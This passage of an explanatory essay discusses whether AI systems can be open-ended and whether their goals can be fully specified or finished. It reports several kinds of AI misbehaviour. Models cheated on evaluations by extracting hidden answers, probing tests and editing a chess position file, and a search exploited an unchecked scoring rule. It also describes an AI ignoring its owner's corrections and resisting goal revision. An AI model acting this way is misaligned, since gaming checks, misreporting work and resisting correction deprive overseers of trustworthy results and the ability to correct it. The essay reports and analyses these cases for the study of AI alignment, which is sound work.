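- Learnability: for every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

Here ℓ(t, T) is the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts, and E is the average over any randomness. Novelty means that, however many artifacts the observer has seen, a less predictable one always lies further ahead. Learnability means that seeing more artifacts always improves the prediction of any later one. Hughes and colleagues cite the researcher Lisa Soros, who said such a system surprises us "in a way that makes sense in retrospect".

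The table shows a simple case in which the error is T − t.

| Artifacts seen | Error on number 4 | Error on number 5 | Error on number 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Errors grow from left to right (novelty) and shrink from top to bottom (learnability). If this pattern continues forever, the system is open-ended.

However, the definition doesn't require the surprises to stay large. An error of 1/t − 1/T also grows with T and shrinks with t, so a system with this error qualifies. But after 10 artifacts, no later one can cause an error above 0.1, and after 1,000, none above 0.001. The system would count as open-ended for ever, even though its discoveries would soon hardly matter.

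### Two televisions

Hughes and colleagues test the definition on a television that shows random noise. If each dot on the screen is black or white with equal probability, the observer gradually learns this and predicts better. After that, every picture still differs from the last, but none is harder to predict on average than any other, so the television fails the novelty condition.

Suppose someone keeps switching the television to a randomly chosen channel, and each channel has its own unrelated pattern of noise. A new channel can always surprise the observer, but the television fails the learnability condition because the old channels give no clue about the next one.

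A system that looks only for surprise can keep finding it endlessly without discovering anything. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues put a television showing random pictures into a virtual maze, where a program earned rewards for seeing things it couldn't predict. The television greatly slowed the program's exploration of the maze.

### Why the answer depends on the observer

Hughes and colleagues give the example of a system that designs aircraft. A mouse can't learn from the designs, and an alien who knows far more about flight than people do finds nothing new in them. A student of aerospace engineering finds them new and can learn from them, so the system is open-ended only for the student.

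The observer also decides which features of an artifact matter. For example, a researcher reading another laboratory's papers tries to predict the results and ignores the font. Hughes and colleagues require the observer to choose the measure of error in advance, without knowing the system. Otherwise, an observer could ignore the system's work and call the system open-ended because of the observer's own ideas.

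The definition is still objective, because once someone has specified the observer, anyone can test how well that observer's predictions improve. But Hughes and colleagues ran no such tests on the systems they discuss. They judged the systems informally, based on how they work and on published results.

### Finite and infinite open-endedness

Hughes and colleagues call a system finitely open-ended if it meets both conditions up to some time limit, and infinitely open-ended if it meets them however long the observer watches. Someone who reads Wikipedia articles in a suitable order might find new and understandable material for years. But the reader would eventually forget earlier articles, and later ones would then stop being learnable. For example, an article on the chain rule is hard to follow for someone who has forgotten what a derivative is.

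Any observer with a finite memory faces a version of this problem. A 3-bit memory has eight possible arrangements, so it allows at most eight different predictions of artifact number 100. But the definition requires the prediction to improve with each of the 99 earlier artifacts, which is impossible if the system isn't random. A larger memory only postpones the failure, although Hughes and colleagues also suggest weaker versions of the condition that allow occasional exceptions.

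No finite run can show that a system is open-ended forever, because the novelty condition requires something less predictable after every artifact, including the last one recorded. A system that has made a discovery every day for ten years might never make another. A plateau doesn't prove that discovery has ended either, because the next artifact could be a surprise. Only a proof about how the system works could settle the question, much as the Busy Beaver team had to prove that certain machines never halt.

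### Games and virtual worlds

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, improved by playing against itself. Hughes and colleagues treat each version of its strategy as an artifact. AlphaGo's moves surprised professionals, who could then learn from them. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, using a Go program to judge their quality. After programs surpassed human players, the players made better decisions and tried more moves that nobody had recorded before. These new moves also tended to be better than new moves from before that point.

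AlphaGo can't be open-ended forever, because Go has a finite number of positions and a perfect strategy. An observer who already knew that strategy would find nothing new in any version. An average player eventually finds the program's play too strange to learn from. In DeepMind's results, a later version, AlphaGo Zero, improved rapidly for a few days and then much more slowly for the rest of a 40-day run.

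DeepMind's AdA agent learned to solve tasks in a virtual world with 25 billion of them. Training favoured the tasks from which the agent had most to learn, so an observer could watch it acquire one ability after another. According to Hughes and colleagues, the novelty began to level off after about a month of training. A larger neural network or a larger set of tasks let the agent handle more kinds of world, which suggests that the size of each had limited it.

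An earlier system, POET, generated new obstacle courses while it trained programs to cross them. It sometimes moved a program from one course to another, which let programs master courses they couldn't learn by training on those courses alone. But POET built the courses from a fixed set of features, such as gaps and rough ground. Hughes and colleagues expect POET to stop producing anything new once its programs can cross every possible course.

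### Programs that rewrite programs

Language models gave these systems a better source of variations, because a model trained on human code is much more likely to produce a working program than a random change is. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent, built with a language model, that edits its own code. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, an imaginary program that changes itself only after proving the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

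It starts with one agent and repeats four steps:

1. It chooses an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. That agent studies its own failures and proposes an improvement.
3. The agent edits a copy of its own code to make the improvement.
4. The system tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

The archive also keeps weak agents, because an agent that scores badly may contain an idea that helps later. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents.

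| Test | Starting agent | Best agent after 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (faults in real software) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot (tasks in several programming languages) | 14.2% | 30.7% |

Part of the apparent gain on such tests comes from picking the luckiest agent. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, but 30.7% on the full test. Most of the improvement was real, though. When Zhang and colleagues ran the best and starting SWE-bench agents with a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent scored 59.5% and the starting agent scored 19.0%.

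A version in which the original agent made all the changes improved at first and then quickly levelled off. The full system did better, but its run took about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues say it is an open question whether a longer run would bring further gains. The system could change its tools and working methods but not the underlying language model or the rules for choosing agents. Its target was also fixed, since a SWE-bench score cannot exceed 100%.

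### AlphaEvolve's discoveries

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has produced the best-known discoveries of this kind. A person supplies a starting program and another program that scores any solution. Language models propose changes to the code, the scoring program tests them, and the system uses some of the better programs as examples for the next proposals (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025).

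AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, which are grids of numbers. The school method takes 64 multiplications, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. AlphaEvolve's method takes 48 and also works for complex numbers. Other methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but mathematicians can't apply them repeatedly to multiply larger matrices.

| Problem | Best result before | AlphaEvolve |
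|---|---|---|
| Multiplications for two 4 × 4 matrices | 49 | 48 |
| Multiplications for a 3 × 4 and a 4 × 7 matrix | 66 | 63 |
| Multiplications for two 5 × 5 matrices | 93 | 93 |
| Total radius of 26 circles packed into a square | 2.6340 | 2.6358 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380926 | 0.380924 |

On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. Novikov and colleagues think many of the results it only matched can't be improved. The new results are real discoveries, but most of the numerical gains are small, and no search can improve on the best possible solution to its problem.

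AlphaEvolve also can't choose its own problems. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used it spent many months learning how to state their goals so that it would produce valid solutions. AlphaEvolve needs a computer to score every solution, so it can't be used for work that requires a person to carry out experiments. AlphaEvolve and the people who keep giving it new problems might be open-ended together, even if AlphaEvolve alone isn't.

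### Attempts to remove the limits

Later systems try to remove particular limits. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, a system that can also edit the procedure it uses to improve itself. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which appears in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), scores an agent by all its descendants, because a mediocre agent may be the best starting point for others. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) develops tasks and language models together, so that the tasks need not run out as the models improve.

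*ExpEvolve* (2026) treats levelling off as a normal part of a search. It declares a plateau when the best score has stayed the same, to within one part in ten thousand, for several generations. It then changes how it looks for ideas until the score improves. This may help a search escape from a dead end, but the method can't distinguish a dead end from the best possible solution.

### Whether more computation brings more discoveries

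The evidence from longer searches is mixed. *Position* (2026) compared two methods over 1 to 12 rounds of improvement. One kept improving throughout, and the other soon levelled off. Twelve rounds are too few to show much about continued discovery.

In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three methods on five tasks, with 40 separate 200-step searches for each combination. In the nine combinations that involved computer systems, the best result needed between 40 and 171 steps, and the remaining steps didn't improve on it. Starting another search was often a better use of computing power than continuing an old one. These results show that more steps don't bring steady progress, though a search that has stalled for 30 steps could still improve later.

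With more computation, one method discovered a way to cheat on a scheduling task. Its best program scheduled only one of the 100 jobs, but the scoring program never checked that the schedule was complete. As a result, it received a score more than four times higher than any earlier result.

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 such searches, each 100 steps long, from four systems. A typical run made a few large gains and then stopped improving. In mathematics, the best program was usually only about six edits away from the starting program, so most of the work had gone into branches that did not lead to it. About 30% of added lines of code were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, and this share grew over time in 118 of the runs.

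Pelleriti and colleagues also tested whether late progress came from new ideas. They took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and used a standard method to adjust only the numbers in them, with 24 trials per program. For 13 of 15 programs, this matched or beat the run's final result. Much of the later search had apparently been tuning existing ideas.

These studies are evidence that present methods would not keep discovering if left running, but they don't show that open-ended discovery is impossible. The runs were short, each had a fixed scoring rule, and the language models didn't learn from what the search found.

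### Whether superhuman AI must be open-ended

Hughes and colleagues claim that any artificial superhuman intelligence must be open-ended. They define such an intelligence as an AI that can do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. They argue that people accumulate knowledge and technology through open-ended discovery, so an AI that surpasses people must be capable of it too.

If the tasks include making new discoveries indefinitely, the conclusion follows, but the definition of superhuman AI then already contains it. If the tasks are the jobs people do today, the conclusion doesn't follow. The program that plays perfect checkers can't improve, yet it will never lose to a person. Similarly, an AI that had stopped learning could be better than every doctor and engineer even if it didn't keep making new discoveries.

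The learnability condition creates another gap, because an AI might make discoveries that no person could understand, even with help. Such an AI would be superhuman but, by this definition, not open-ended for human observers. Hughes and colleagues recognise this and say that developers should build systems that help people keep up. Their recommendation about which superhuman AI to build implies that other kinds are possible.

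The rest of their case is a prediction about how AI will progress. They believe that training larger models on fixed collections of human data will soon bring little improvement and won't be enough for superhuman AI. They argue that an observer who could model all the training data would eventually find nothing new in the model's output. But no person can model that much data, so the argument doesn't show that people would stop learning from the model. They accept that a sufficient dataset could exist in principle, but doubt that anyone could collect it efficiently in advance, because people rarely record all the failed attempts behind a discovery. They expect faster progress from systems that guess, test and correct, as in Deutsch's account of knowledge.

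Some later evidence favours the bet. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) notes that research ideas from language models at first ranked above human ideas for novelty, but the ranking reversed once researchers had carried them out. It also notes that models do produce new results when a search automatically tests their proposals, as in AlphaEvolve. However, Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve works better with stronger language models, so improving the models still helps. Developers now also train models by rewarding correct answers, so it is hard to tell how far training on human data alone could have gone.

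## Whether a goal can be fully specified

Goals written for AI systems can have two separate problems. A goal can leave out something that matters, like the scoring rule that accepted a nearly empty schedule. Its terms can also lose their meaning as the agent learns more about the world. Suppose an agent's goal is to protect a certain species of trout. If it floods a village to give the trout more room, the goal has left something out. If biologists discover that the trout are two species, the agent has to work out which of them the goal covers.

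### Goals that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model of a goal that omits some of what a person values. The person values several attributes of the world, and because resources are limited, more of one eventually means less of another. The person gives an AI a proxy goal, a measurable stand-in for what they want, based on only some of these attributes. The AI then increases the proxy as much as it can.

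Suppose a care home has 24 hours of staff time a day to divide between cleaning, medical care and keeping residents company. Each activity gets at least one hour and earns one more point each time its hours double. The manager tells a scheduling program to maximise the points for cleaning and medical care, which are easy to measure, and doesn't mention keeping residents company.

| Cleaning (hours) | Medical care (hours) | Company (hours) | Proxy score | True value |
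|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| 10 | 10 | 4 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| 11 | 11 | 2 | 6.9 | 7.9 |
| 11.5 | 11.5 | 1 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

The program does some good at first, because the home had too little cleaning and medical care. After the second row, the proxy keeps rising while the true value falls. Diminishing returns don't prevent the harm, since the true value loses 1.6 points between the third row and the last, while the proxy gains only 0.4.

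Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that an AI with such a goal can eventually push the true value below any level one cares to name. This holds whichever attributes the goal mentions, under the following conditions:

- The person always prefers more of every attribute.
- The goal rewards more of each attribute it mentions, but mentions fewer than the person values.
- The AI keeps going until the proxy is as high as it can get.
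- For any level of true value, the possible states that are at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or makes things worse than that level.
- At least one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough.

In the care home, the true value falls no lower than 7.0 because company must get at least one hour. If company could drop to a thousandth of an hour, the true value would fall to about −2.8. The condition about bounded sets also matters, because if every hour were worth the same wherever the staff spent it, taking hours from company would do no harm. But most things people want become more valuable as they become scarcer, so the theorem covers many realistic cases.

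In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, a website's designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community. Whichever two they put in the goal, the total value of all four eventually falls below its starting level.

One remedy is for the AI to leave unchanged everything the goal doesn't mention. The scheduling program would then have to keep the 16 hours of company, and any gain in the proxy would be a real gain. But the program would need to know what it mustn't change, and the manager failed to list those things.

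Another remedy is to revise the goal as things change. At the start, an extra hour is worth most in cleaning and medical care, so the manager's goal works well for a while. Once each task gets eight hours, an extra hour is worth the same in all of them, and a manager who checked the schedule then would stop the program. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this kind of supervision can work if the AI doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. The AI also mustn't obstruct changes to its goal. If it might waste resources without limit, the only choice that is safe in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

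### How rarely a proxy is completely safe

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues asked when a proxy can never mislead an agent. They call a proxy hackable if some change to the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) would raise the expected proxy reward but lower the expected true reward.

In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is safe if the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms, because it never ranks fewer clean rooms above more.

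Even that proxy fails once chance is involved. Suppose one robot cleans the attic every day and nothing else, while another cleans the kitchen every day and the attic on nine days out of ten. The proxy rates the first robot higher (1 against 0.9), although its true reward is lower (1 against 1.9).

Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. If the agent can use any policy, including ones that involve chance, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. This remains true even if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy. If the agent has a finite set of policies, some useful unhackable proxy nearly always exists, though it may be hard to find.

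This result seems to rule out giving an AI a narrow task without also describing everything else people value. But the definition may be too strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It counts a proxy reward as hackable if it could lead an agent astray, and many such proxies never do. For example, a reward for washing dishes counts as hackable if the robot could do more good by solving climate change, although a robot is unlikely to discover how to do that while learning to wash dishes.

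Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking more practically. They start from a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward tend to rise and fall together. Reward hacking occurs if an agent trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than Skalse's and proves that, under certain assumptions, its method of correcting a proxy prevents hacking in this sense. This guarantee is useful but modest, because a car that drives slightly better than people could still be ignoring something important.

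### Incomplete contracts

Lawyers and economists have studied omissions in contracts for much longer than AI researchers have studied omissions in goals. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI's reward to a contract between an employer and a worker. A complete contract would fix the worker's reward for every action in every possible situation, and almost nobody can write one. Even a simple promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

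The reasons for these gaps apply to AI too. People can't think of every situation, and covering the ones they do think of takes time and money. Some things that matter are hard to describe or measure. Sometimes people leave a gap deliberately, because they expect to know more later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that errors in specifying rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

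Rewarding the parts of a goal that can be measured doesn't always help. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, the teachers may spend less time on creative problem-solving, which is harder to test. Economists have shown that a fixed salary can work better. Similarly, a self-driving car with a strong reward for speed might stop making room for other drivers, so its designers may get better results from a weaker reward.

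Contracts work despite their gaps because people fill in what is missing. Suppose a company pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and somebody puts a vase in her path. The contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around it because she knows that breaking it would be wrong and that she might lose her job or have to pay for it. A robot with the same reward would knock the vase over if the quickest route went through it.

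A rule against disturbing anything wouldn't be enough, because the right action depends on the situation. If the boxes contain equipment for treating injured people, the vase hardly matters, unless it is a sacred object. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore think an AI will need to consult human laws and customs, as the worker does, instead of relying on its reward alone.

The comparison shows that an incomplete goal can be good enough, but only if whoever pursues it understands what people expect and has a reason to act on it. The worker already shares most of her employer's assumptions, and a court can punish her if she ignores them. A designer who wants an AI to fill gaps in the same way has to build in both the understanding and the reason.

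### When an agent's model of the world changes

A goal that mentions everything people value could still fail if the agent learns that the world isn't made of the things the goal refers to. Suppose an agent has to keep a room at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its ontology (the set of things and properties it uses to describe the world) may no longer treat atoms as distinct objects. This is called an ontological crisis, a term from de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011).

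Designers can keep a goal meaningful when the agent's theories change by defining it in terms of the agent's own inputs, as Hutter did with AIXI's reward signal. But an agent rewarded for a thermometer's reading, for example, could tamper with the thermometer instead of changing the temperature of the room, which is what the designers care about.

Another way is to translate the goal. In de Blanc's example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five places. His program translates the goal as follows:

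1. It guesses a map that gives, for each place in the new corridor, the probability that it corresponds to each place in the old one. It also guesses a map in the other direction.
2. It uses the maps to predict, with each model, what the other model says will happen after each step and what the agent will see.
3. It measures the errors in these predictions.
4. It adjusts the maps to reduce the errors, and repeats this until small changes no longer help.

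The value of a new place is then the average value of the old places it corresponds to, weighted by their probabilities. The table shows the result for de Blanc's goal and for an invented goal of standing in the second place from the left.

| New place | Old place | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
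| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The translation works well for the right end, because the agent sees the same thing there in both models. For the second place, the translation makes the middle of the corridor half as good as the goal, although the person who set the goal may not have wanted the agent there at all.

The method also can't recover a distinction that the old model didn't make. In the old corridor, "the right end" and "three steps from the left end" were the same place, but in the new one they aren't. The program picks the right end, and if the designer had meant three steps from the left end, nothing in either model would show it.

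The method also applies only to models with a finite number of states, and it takes too much computation for large ones. Even for the corridor, the program found different solutions from different starting guesses, and de Blanc kept the best of ten runs. He called the method ad hoc and hoped others would find a better one.

### The diamond maker

*Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky and others explained problems in AI safety, describes a hypothetical agent whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond seems easy to define, since the amount of it is the number of carbon atoms that are each bonded to four other carbon atoms. Programmers who know about atoms but not what is inside them might represent carbon as a basic kind of object and have the agent count the objects with the right bonds.

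When the agent learns nuclear physics, its best model of the world no longer has carbon atoms as basic objects. People would say that a carbon atom has turned out to be a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* restates the goal in roughly this way, counting carbon nuclei with any number of neutrons. But nobody had a general formula that would make an agent revise its goal as people would.

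An agent designed to increase the number of diamonds might behave very strangely if it couldn't revise its ontology. If it could consider only worlds made of basic atoms, it would have to explain the results of quantum experiments within such a world. Its simplest explanation might be that a gigantic computer made of basic atoms was simulating quantum physics. The agent would then try to increase the number of diamonds in the imaginary world containing the computer, and its behavior in the real world would be hard to predict.

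A commenter on the page argues that the problem comes from the example, because no one would build a capable AI by writing a model of the world by hand and pointing to the diamonds in it. An AI that could learn the word "diamond" could use the same ability to update the word's meaning. This is a good reply for ordinary cases, since jewellers didn't have to relearn which stones were diamonds when chemists learned what atoms are made of.

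The reply is less convincing for borderline cases. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons. An agent that knows everything about carbon-14 could still be unsure whether to count it, because the programmers may never have thought about neutrons. Arbital compares this to the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. Biologists can describe a chimpanzee's brain and abilities in detail, but people still have to decide how much its interests matter. New cases of this kind will keep appearing if new knowledge does.

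### Whether a more intelligent agent would know what was meant

More intelligence should help with both problems in one way, since an agent that understood people well could infer that the manager of the care home wanted the residents to have company, and that the diamond buyer didn't care about neutrons. But it may understand this and still do something else.

A tax lawyer may know exactly what lawmakers intended and use a loophole anyway. The better she understands the law and its purpose, the more loopholes she may find. Similarly, if training has made an AI pursue a proxy for what its designers wanted, understanding their intentions better could help it predict which shortcuts they won't notice. Whether it acts as they intended depends on whether they have made their intentions part of what it pursues.

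Recent tests show that real agents have this problem too. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task that the model could complete half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its early submissions to run code that revealed information about the hidden tests.

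METR's estimate depended mostly on how it scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR normally counts cheating as failure, and that by this method GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Based on other evidence, including test scores from OpenAI, it judged that the model wasn't far ahead of the best existing systems.

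The result shows how hard it is to specify a goal even for programming tasks that a computer can mark. Passing the tests was a proxy for solving the problem, and a capable model found ways to pass them without solving it. Missing rules don't fully explain this, because the task had explicitly forbidden some of the methods. A longer list of rules might not have stopped the model from using them.

METR also notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate isn't a fixed property of GPT-5.6 Sol. R&D World reports that OpenAI acknowledged similar behaviour in its safety document, which mentions cheating on tasks and fabricated research results.

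Penalising the cheating that people notice may not be enough, because it rewards a model for not getting caught, which is a proxy for honesty. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so obvious, since this suggested that OpenAI would also detect something worse. METR might worry more if future models cheated much less, because those models could have learned to avoid detection.

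### Uncertainty about what people want

Some researchers would rather have an AI try to satisfy people's preferences, while being uncertain what they are, than give it a fixed goal. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that such an AI might value human corrections because they would improve its estimate of those preferences.

Suppose a gardening robot estimates a 60% chance that its owner would like a new pond, which would be worth 10 points, and a 40% chance that the owner would hate it, which would be worth -10. If the robot digs without asking, the expected value is 2. If it asks first, the owner will stop it from digging an unwanted pond, so the expected value is 6. The robot therefore has a reason to ask and to accept being stopped.

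That reason weakens as the robot learns. Once it is 99% sure that the owner wants the pond, digging immediately is worth 9.8 and asking is worth 9.9. If the owner gives the wrong answer 2% of the time, asking is worth only 9.7, and the robot does better by ignoring the owner. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference, and an entry on Arbital describes it as the reason moral uncertainty doesn't stop an AI from defending its off-switch.

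This may not matter much if the robot has learned the owner's preferences correctly, but it is dangerous if the robot learns in the wrong way. For example, an AI that treated whatever people click on as what they want could become very confident about the wrong preferences, and more data of the same kind would only increase its confidence. Uncertainty shifts part of the original problem to specifying how behaviour reveals preferences, which designers still have to do. An AI that needs to consult its programmers also has to keep recognising them as its model of the world changes.

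### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that an AI should do what people would want under better conditions. In one example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. A helper who knows this and hands over box A follows Fred's request without giving him the diamond he wants.

Yudkowsky extends this idea to everyone. He defines humanity's extrapolated volition as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people we want to be. The AI would also consider how people would develop together, since they learn from one another. It would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed strongly enough.

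This proposal addresses the problem of omission. Yudkowsky compares a list of moral rules to a function with too few terms. If people have hundreds of separate desires and programmers give an AI only ten rules, it may sacrifice everything else to satisfy those ten. An AI that worked out people's wishes from their minds wouldn't depend on the programmers to list them all. Yudkowsky meant the proposal only as a starting point. If people's improved wishes favoured a different system, the AI would replace itself with that system.

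The main objection is that improved preferences may not converge. Two people who start with different values might still disagree after learning all the same facts. Even one person might end up with different values depending on what they learned first. And if knowledge can grow forever, a person may never know enough. Someone might support a policy after learning one fact, oppose it after learning another, and support it again after a third. The AI would have to stop adding facts at some point, and its answer could depend on when it stopped.

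Yudkowsky anticipated much of this. He used "spread" for how unpredictable a person's improved wishes are, "muddle" for how much those wishes contradict one another, and "distance" for how hard they would be to explain to the person today. He argued that the AI should leave people's options open when these are large, and that it should call a programmer or shut down safely if human wishes are too chaotic to predict at all.

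He also thought that preventing something should require less agreement than bringing it about. He wrote that if people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody can understand today, that might justify preventing the destruction of cheesecake but not making everyone eat it. Even someone who doesn't know what a solar system is wouldn't want a machine to fill it with paperclips. So people could agree on many things to avoid even if they never agreed on a single best future.

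This makes the lack of convergence less dangerous, but the designers still have to choose how much agreement is enough and how far to extrapolate. Yudkowsky accepted that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different results, and wrote that he might abandon the idea within a year. The proposal describes what a good goal might be like, but nobody knows how to program it.

### Complete goals and limited agents

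Some goals can be fully specified. The rules of chess determine, for every possible position, which moves are legal and whether either player has won. A proof checker such as Coq or Lean can determine whether each step of a formal proof follows from the ones before. More intelligence doesn't make these goals ambiguous, since the definition of a win stays the same however strong a chess program becomes.

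However, these goals are complete only within the game or the formal system. In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies the risks of AI, told several models to win against a strong chess program and let them run commands on the computer. Some, including OpenAI's o1-preview, tried to alter the file that recorded the position. Chess has no rule against this because a player at a board can't do it. Similarly, a proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but people still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended.

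However, a goal only needs to be right about situations that the agent can bring about. If the care home's program could assign at most eight hours each to cleaning and medical care, the manager's incomplete goal would do no harm. Skalse and colleagues likewise conclude that designers can prevent hacking by limiting the agent's policies or how strongly it optimises. A thermostat's very crude goal is safe because the thermostat can only turn the heating on and off.

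If AI has a ceiling, designers need to anticipate only what an agent at that level could do. This helps only if the ceiling is low enough for people to foresee the results and they know roughly where it is. The physical limits on computing are far too high to help. A practical limit, such as a shortage of chips, might be low enough, but a better chip could remove it.

Designers could instead write a goal for the system they have now and revise it before building a more capable one. This works only if people can keep up. If AI began to improve itself quickly, a goal that was adequate in January might be unsafe by March, and the system might by then be able to resist a revision.

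## Whether a goal can be finished

If an AI stopped once its task was done, people would have time to check the result before giving it another goal. Whether it can ever finish depends on the goal. There are four main kinds:

| Kind of goal | Example |
|---|---|
| Reached and verifiable | Find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 91 |
| Reached but never certain | Make exactly one million paperclips |
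| Always improvable | Drink a wine at its best, when it improves forever |
| Impossible | Checkmate an opponent with only a king |

Anyone who factors 91 into 7 and 13 can check the answer with one multiplication. An extremely cautious agent might still doubt that it had multiplied correctly. Programs normally don't keep rechecking, because programmers write them to stop when a check succeeds. An agent whose goal was to be as sure as possible of its answer would not have that reason to stop, even with a problem this simple.

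### A million paperclips

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an AI with the goal of making a million paperclips. It makes and counts them, but its cameras or memory could be faulty. Bostrom writes that a sensible AI "would never assign exactly zero probability" to the possibility that it has failed, so it should keep working. John Danaher quotes the argument on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies.

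Suppose the AI's utility is 1 if there are exactly one million paperclips and 0 otherwise, and effort costs nothing. After the first count, it is 99.9% sure that it has succeeded. A recount lets it find and correct a mistake. If each recount catches nine out of ten of the remaining mistakes, the AI's confidence, which is also its expected utility, rises as follows:

| Recounts | Confidence | Gain from the latest recount |
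|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.999 | |
| 1 | 0.9999 | 0.0009 |
| 2 | 0.99999 | 0.00009 |
| 3 | 0.999999 | 0.000009 |

Each gain in certainty is a tenth of the one before, but it is never zero, so an AI with no other goal has a reason to keep checking. When ordinary counting no longer helps, it might look for better instruments. Bostrom imagines it building a huge computer to search for obscure ways in which it could have failed. The argument also applies to smaller targets, and *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, makes it for ten paperclips.

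The AI stops recounting if its goal includes a penalty for effort. With a penalty of 0.0005 points per recount, it recounts once, and with a penalty of only a billionth of a point, it stops after six. But the penalty has to cover whatever the AI might use up. If its designers penalize it only for using its own electricity, it could still take over other people's computers, because the goal omits something the designers value.

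A deadline can also help. If only the number of paperclips at six o'clock matters, nothing the AI does later can change its utility. *Superintelligence 12* suggests short time horizons for this reason, along with goals that take few resources to achieve. However, a very capable AI could still do a lot of damage before six o'clock.

Danaher wrote that he didn't know what to make of such remote possibilities. The argument applies to an agent that has one goal and no penalty for effort, and developers don't build most present AI systems that way. Present systems can fail to stop for simpler reasons. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a group of language-model agents in which one verifies the answers that others find. The verifier keeps rejecting them, and the repeated revisions can turn a success into a failure. It does this because it puts its own part of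 the work ahead of the overall task, not because it is responding to tiny probabilities.

### Aiming for good enough

The economist Herbert Simon used the word satisficing for choosing something good enough instead of looking for the best. A satisficer aims for a range of acceptable outcomes, as *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) explains. For example, the paperclip AI could accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of success.

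This would prevent endless recounts, but it might not prevent extreme methods. Suppose the AI is considering three plans:

| Plan | Chance of success | Good enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0% | No |
| Run the factory and count once | 99% | Yes |
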